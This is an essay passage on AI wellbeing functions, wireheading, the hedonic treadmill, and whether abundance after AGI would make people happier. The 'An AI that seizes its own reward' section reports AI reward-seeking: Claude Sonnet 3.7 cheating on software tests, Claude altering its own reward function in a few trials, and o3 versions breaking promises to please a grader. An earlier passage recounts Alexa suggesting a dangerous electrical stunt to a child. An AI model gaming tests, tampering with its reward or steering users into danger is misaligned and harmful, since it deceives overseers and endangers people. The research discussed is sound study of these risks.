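To act on any of these accounts, an AI needs a way to compare outcomes. *Happiness* proposes a wellbeing function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is for the people affected. In one project, annotators rated how pleasant various written scenarios were, and researchers trained a model to predict the ratings of new ones. The textbook gives three of the model's scores:

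| Scenario | Score |
|---|---|
| Pulling a lever so that a train hits one person instead of three | −4.6 |
| Not pulling the lever | −7.9 |
| Touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger that is plugged in | −6 |

The model ranks the two choices about the lever as most people would. But it also rates an electric shock as worse than sending a train into somebody. It may be scoring how unpleasant each scenario would be for the narrator rather than adding up the harm to everyone involved. The coin example comes from a real incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested the stunt to a ten-year-old girl who had asked for a challenge.

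The textbook also suggests using such a function as an "artificial conscience" for an AI with some other goal. If an action's wellbeing score falls below a threshold τ, the AI subtracts a penalty γ from the reward it expects from that action. Suppose τ is −5 and γ is 10, and the AI expects a reward of 8 for leaving the lever alone and 6 for pulling it. Leaving the lever alone scores −7.9 for wellbeing, so its expected reward falls to −2. Pulling the lever scores −4.6, so its expected reward stays at 6 and the AI pulls it.

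A threshold like this can block actions that make people miserable, but it can't block wireheading if the function measures pleasure, because wireheaded people would score very high. A function trained on written scenarios might do better. Most people dislike the idea of wireheading, so annotators would probably rate "a machine puts an electrode in my brain" low, however pleasant the result.

The same feature becomes a weakness once people adapt, though this is an inference from research on adaptation and the textbook doesn't make it. An annotator who reads about a new car or a serious injury will probably rate how it would feel at first, so the function learns first reactions rather than lasting effects. The accident victims in the 1978 study were happier than outsiders might expect, which suggests that the two can differ widely.

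Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new car raises someone's happiness by 4 points at first and the gain halves every year, while a weekly evening with friends raises it by 1 point for good. A function that scores first reactions would rate the car four times as highly. Over forty years, though, the yearly gains add up to about 8 points for the car and 40 for the friends. An AI that followed the function would keep buying people new things as the gains from the old ones faded.

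Annotators who allowed for adaptation would reduce the error, but it would be safer to ask people who have lived with a change for several years. This fits with the recommendation in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* to accept that every measure of wellbeing is imperfect and to look at people's experience over both the short and long term.

### One lottery win, four goals

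How an AI would value a lottery win depends heavily on the goal it is given. The table lists life satisfaction separately because psychologists often measure it, although Hendrycks classes it as a kind of stated preference.

| The AI's goal | Does a win help for long? | How the goal could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary pleasure | Perhaps not | The AI wireheads the winner |
| Life satisfaction | Yes, on the Swedish evidence | The AI talks people into judging their lives less strictly |
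| Preference satisfaction | Yes, if the winner still wants the money | The AI gives people desires that are easy to satisfy |
| Objective goods | Only if the money brings things like health or knowledge | The AI imposes achievements that people don't enjoy |

Adaptation is the biggest problem for an AI that aims at momentary pleasure. If the thrill of winning the lottery disappears, such an AI has no reason to hand out money, whereas an AI that promotes life satisfaction does. An AI that satisfies preferences may or may not have a reason. Buying a ticket reveals a wish to win, but a player who knew that winners don't necessarily feel happier might stop caring about the jackpot, or might still want it for the security. Winning could also change what the person wants. Hendrycks raises this problem for parenthood and religious conversion, and asks whether the preferences from before or after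 the change should count.

### Would wireheading be so bad?

If felt happiness were all that mattered, an electrode that produced it safely and permanently would be a great success. The futurist Greg Stock once told Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery because they would be more fun than making real discoveries. Yudkowsky replied that, if so, he would make sure never to take them.

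Yudkowsky argues that people can value happiness and other things too. Someone who takes ibuprofen to write without a headache values both the relief and the writing. Similarly, he thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and enjoys doing so. He also cares whether people reach their future through their own efforts, even if they would never notice an AI steering them. None of this depends on the treadmill, since he would refuse a happiness pill even if its effect never faded.

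A commenter called Toby replied that this confuses what people want with what is good for them. A person might be unwilling to take the pill because of how human minds work, but still have a better life after taking it. Another commenter answered that a world with the greatest possible sum of happiness might consist of computers running one blissful simulation over and over, and asked whether anyone should want that.

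Taylor offers a different argument for wireheading, which is that doctors try to lift depressed people to an average mood, and the average is a fairly arbitrary place to stop. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay on how people might be happy all the time, argues that critics use wireheading to end conversations about hedonism without looking for the best version of the idea. These arguments support letting people raise their own mood more than they support having an AI do it to them.

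The textbook's replies to wireheading rely on the same distinction. On the objective goods theory, a wireheaded person may still lack friendship, knowledge and achievement, however pleasant life feels. Autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life, is plausibly one of these goods too, so an AI should rarely if ever conclude that it can improve someone's life by imposing an experience on them. But the textbook also points out that if nothing counts as good for people unless they choose it and enjoy it, it's unclear whether goods other than autonomy and happiness still matter in their own right.

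### An AI that seizes its own reward

An AI that wireheads would take over whatever produces its reward, perhaps by pressing its own reward button. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that most trained agents wouldn't want to do this. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task to finishing the task without getting reward.

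Turner argues that reward during training strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When someone enjoys a slice of pizza, the brain strengthens thoughts that were mostly about friends, hunger and the way to the shop. Similarly, if a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot comes to care about rubbish. It may later work out that the button changes its motivation. But if it pressed the button itself, it would learn to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor, so it has a reason not to press it.

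Turner's post applies to one family of training methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour without giving it a model of the world to plan with. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a LessWrong question from 2024, notes that the writer gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks a broad range of algorithms produce agents that aim at reward. One reviewer of Turner's post agreed that trained agents don't by definition pursue reward, but thought many would, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheating on software tests.

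Turner answers that cheating on a test is different from wanting the reward number itself. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead Claude to alter its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner still thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he thought in 2022, because language models learn about reward from text before they are trained with rewards, and the later training could strengthen any thoughts they have about it.

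More recent evidence shows models responding more to the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training and trained copies of them on invented documents about what the grader rewards. A version from late in o3's reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was adapting its behavior to suit the grader, which is still well short of taking control of it. The test also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else.

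## Whether abundance after AGI would make people happier

AI systems might make everyone much richer without wireheading people or seizing their own reward. Rich countries have already been through a smaller version of this change, and economists have argued for fifty years about whether it made people happier.

### The Easterlin paradox

The Easterlin paradox is named after the economist Richard Easterlin, who pointed out in 1974 that rich Americans reported being happier than poor ones, yet Americans overall had become no happier since the 1940s, even though their incomes had risen a great deal.

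Comparison with others can explain both findings, because growth that raises everyone's income still leaves the rich ahead of the poor. Adaptation explains why growth doesn't make people happier, since they get used to each rise in income. But full adaptation has trouble explaining why people who have been rich for decades are still happier than the poor, because they should be used to their wealth too.

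Other economists doubt that the paradox exists. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Betsey Stevenson draws on her work with Justin Wolfers to argue that growth usually makes people more satisfied. In the Gallup World Poll for 2019 to 2021, a country's average life satisfaction correlates at about 0.8 with the logarithm of its income per person. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at a similar rate within countries, between countries and over time.

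Neither social comparison nor adaptation easily explains the similar slopes within and between countries. If income mattered only through comparison with compatriots, richer people would be happier than others in their country, but richer countries would be no happier than poorer ones. If people adapted fully to their incomes, both slopes would be flat. But rich countries also tend to have cleaner water, better medicine and more freedom, so the correlation doesn't prove that money itself makes people happier.

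Easterlin replied that happiness and income move together over a few years, as economies boom and slump, but that the link disappears over ten years or more. The United States remains the strongest evidence for this view. Stevenson accepts that Americans' wellbeing stagnated in the late twentieth century, and that since the early 1990s fewer have called themselves "very happy" and more "not too happy". She suggests that this is partly because most of the extra income went to the already rich, and partly because Americans became lonelier. The time they spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the fall came before the pandemic. The treadmill predicts that happiness returns to its old level, so it can't explain this decline.

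Experiments can separate the effect of money from everything that comes with it. Swedish lottery winners stayed more satisfied with their lives, but Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, cites a less encouraging trial in which Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a control group $50 a month. The larger payments improved mental health in the first year, but the benefit had disappeared by the second. This looks like adaptation, although the participants knew that the money would stop, and mental health is not the same as life satisfaction.

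### How much happier could growth make people?

When satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. If, for example, a doubling adds half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, then going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year adds half a point, and so does going from $100,000 to $200,000. An extra dollar therefore does ten times as much for the poorer person. This is diminishing marginal utility, and it can hold even if the gains don't fade over time.

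The effect on average satisfaction also depends heavily on who receives the gains. If AGI doubled a country's income and everyone's income doubled with it, average satisfaction would rise by 0.5 points. If the richest tenth started with half of all income and took the whole increase, their income would triple and they would gain about 0.8 points each, but the national average would rise by only 0.08. Stevenson warns that the gains could also take a long time to spread. During the early Industrial Revolution in Britain, output per person grew while wages barely moved, and a typical person born at the start of that period had stopped working before people like them benefited.

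The rule breaks down for the largest gains people expect from AGI. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) expects society's decision-makers to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which would add ten points at half a point each. Someone who starts at 5 would end at 15 on a scale that stops at 10. Either satisfaction must rise more slowly than the logarithm implies, or people must change what they mean by a 10. Stevenson found no income at which satisfaction stops rising, but notes that one may still exist.

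### Meaning without work

Even if abundance makes people more satisfied, it may not make their lives feel more meaningful. Stevenson reports that when Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, people in poorer countries were more likely to say yes. The psychologists Oishi and Diener found that this pattern disappears once they account for religion, which suggests that wealth itself doesn't make life feel less meaningful. Whether people felt proud of something, were bored or did something interesting the day before also has little relation to national income.

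In Japan, richer people report slightly more *ikigai*, a word for what makes life worth living, but the link is much weaker than for life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community are much more strongly linked to *ikigai* than money is. These activities may create a sense of purpose, or people who already have one may be more likely to volunteer.

Losing work would hurt some people more than others. Marinescu cites evidence that losing a job raises the risk of death, and she thinks the income from jobs will be easier to replace than the meaning. Stevenson, however, cites research in which low-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired. Losing a job today also differs from living in a world where hardly anyone works, because an unemployed person today loses status relative to neighbours who have jobs.

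Marinescu borrows two worries from the philosopher John Danaher. If machines do everything that matters, people may lose the sense that their actions achieve anything, and may have fewer chances to do something valuable for others. Her counterexample is Hirayama, the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great care and enjoys his music, his photographs of trees and small acts of kindness. His sense of meaning comes from his attitude to the work, so in principle he could find it in unpaid activities too. But Marinescu doubts this will happen automatically, since wages push people to work and nothing comparable pushes them to find their *ikigai*.

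Rising standards could also use up the gains. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners should have freed housewives' time, but at first people came to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Stevenson expects AI to have a similar effect on office work, raising output and expectations before workers get any extra leisure.

American women's life satisfaction fell over several decades while their economic position improved. The decline affected both mothers with jobs and mothers at home, and Marinescu suggests that both groups suffered from a new expectation that women should succeed in both career and family. Adaptation alone can't produce such a decline, because it only raises people's standards to match their circumstances, whereas social expectations can raise those standards further.

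### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill compares the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century, such as extinction, with how good the long-term future will be if it does. His illustrative figures are an 80% chance of survival and, given survival, a future worth 10% of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

On these numbers, guaranteeing survival would raise its probability by 20 percentage points. Because the expected future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, this would add 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible would add the missing 90% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

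The factor of 36 compares the size of the two problems, not the value of working on them. In a supplement, MacAskill and Philip Trammell guess that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. The result also depends heavily on the 10%, which is a philosophical judgment not based on data.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend that judgment in the essay "No Easy Eutopia". They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to live more or less as they like, and at peace with one another and with nature. They argue that even this could miss most of the possible value, for example by being far too small or by treating digital minds much worse than it could. In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere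 between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but the expected value of the product is only about 0.03, because a low score on any one factor makes the whole product low.

The hedonic treadmill plays only a small part in the series, as an analogy in "No Easy Eutopia" for why utopia looks closer than it is. People think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one particular thing, and once they have it they notice what else is missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people would do the same with a near-perfect society. They add that the analogy could mislead, because a future might lose most of its value without anyone feeling discontented. Its inhabitants might even have engineered themselves to be content with mediocre lives. The series therefore doesn't argue that abundance will fail because people get used to it, and it defines the common-sense utopia as a society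 whose inhabitants are happy.

Abundance could also force a choice between theories of wellbeing. Today, health and money help people whether wellbeing consists of pleasure or of getting what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the two theories will favour different lives once technology can optimise for one or the other. A life designed for pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, while a life designed to satisfy preferences might contain little pleasure. Some compromises may remain possible, such as beings who are both blissful and wise.

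### Would abundance make people generous?

One hopeful argument is that very rich people will run out of things to want for themselves and spend the rest on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill model this with a utility function *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is spending on oneself, *y* is spending on others, and each extra unit of *x* adds less than the last. If *f*(*x*) is 10 × ln(*x*), an extra unit spent on oneself is worth 10/*x*, which drops below 1, the value of a unit spent on others, once *x* passes 10. Someone with 20 units therefore gives away half, and someone with 1,000 gives away 99%.

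They doubt that this will happen on a large scale. Some selfish wants may never run out, since a person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies, or want a bigger art installation than a rival's. Other people may spend their wealth on a misguided ideology. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, yet they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The share is low partly because they reinvest so much, and philanthropy may make up 20–50% of what they spend.

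A treadmill would make matters worse, though the essays don't make this point. Suppose people enjoy only what they spend above the level they are used to, so that *f* becomes 10 × ln(*x* − *a*), where *a* is last year's spending. Someone who starts at zero and doesn't foresee the effect will spend 10 units on themselves in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. If their income is 1,000 units a year, they will have nothing left for others after a century.

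### Steady improvement and novelty

If people adapt to every improvement, one answer is to keep improving their lives. Yudkowsky takes this view in "Continuous Improvement", one of his Fun Theory posts of 2008 and 2009, which ask what would make life worth living once technology had solved most problems. He thinks a good life should keep getting better, so giving people every benefit of a utopia on the first day would be a mistake.

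The earlier model of full adaptation supports his view. If circumstances improve by one point every year, happiness settles at two points above neutral. When the improvement stops, happiness drifts back to neutral, however good life has become.

It would be hard to keep people happier through material wealth alone. If people notice percentage changes, as Helson's theory implies, their circumstances must keep improving by a constant percentage. Growth of 3% a year for a thousand years would multiply wealth by about seven trillion. MacAskill also expects discoveries to slow down as a civilisation runs out of things to invent.

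The pleasure of learning may last longer than the pleasure of buying things. In "Complex Novelty", Yudkowsky argues that the best fun keeps teaching people something new. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to love carving table legs, and has made more than 160,000 of them. The character isn't bored, but Yudkowsky doesn't want a future like that. Nick Bostrom similarly argues in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that advanced technology could remove the feeling of boredom but couldn't guarantee that life remained interesting. Removing the feeling would be enough for someone who cares only about how life feels.

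### Raising the set point

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, proposes using genetic engineering and other biotechnology to greatly raise the level of happiness to which people return. People would still have better and worse days, but even the worse ones would feel good. Unlike with wireheading, they would still respond to what happens to them.

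The science of happiness set points is not firm enough to support this plan to raise them. Long-term satisfaction changes for many people, and positive and negative emotion may not share a single level that could be raised. Twin studies also don't show that anyone could safely become much happier than the happiest people alive.

Pearce could rely on the weaker claim that some people are cheerful all their lives for partly biological reasons. If so, it might be possible to make others more like them, whether or not everyone has a fixed set point. This would be a large improvement for people prone to misery. But moving everyone far beyond the present human range is much more speculative, and a lasting change to human nature would be hard to reverse if it went wrong. MacAskill has a similar worry about self-modification in general, since people could use it to make their present beliefs and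 preferences permanent.

### Minds that habituate less

Digital minds might be designed without the limits of human biology. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue that such minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Hendrycks's textbook also discusses the idea. Digital minds might run faster, cost less to support, or feel more intense pleasure that fades less with repetition.

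A digital mind could gain much more than a person simply by not habituating. If it never got used to the 4-point gain in the earlier example, it would collect 160 points over forty years, twenty times as much as a person who adapted fully. This assumes that digital minds can feel pleasure, and nobody knows whether they can.

One objection, from an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, is that this reasoning could put AIs' happiness before people's needs. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar problem in 1974 with his "utility monster", a creature that enjoys resources so much that utilitarianism would require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it. A utilitarian can reply that happiness matters equally whoever has it, so favouring humans because they are human would be a prejudice. On this view, giving resources to a person would make the world worse if an AI would gain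 twenty times as much from them.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By utilitarian standards, this would be almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think humans might still get more than 90% of the benefit of owning everything, because total resources would be so vast.

That last figure depends on human needs levelling off. If total wealth grew a millionfold, a 0.01% share would leave people a hundred times richer than today. That is between six and seven doublings, compared with about twenty if they received all of it. If satisfaction kept rising with the logarithm of income, as it does in Stevenson's data, they would get only about a third of the possible gain in satisfaction.
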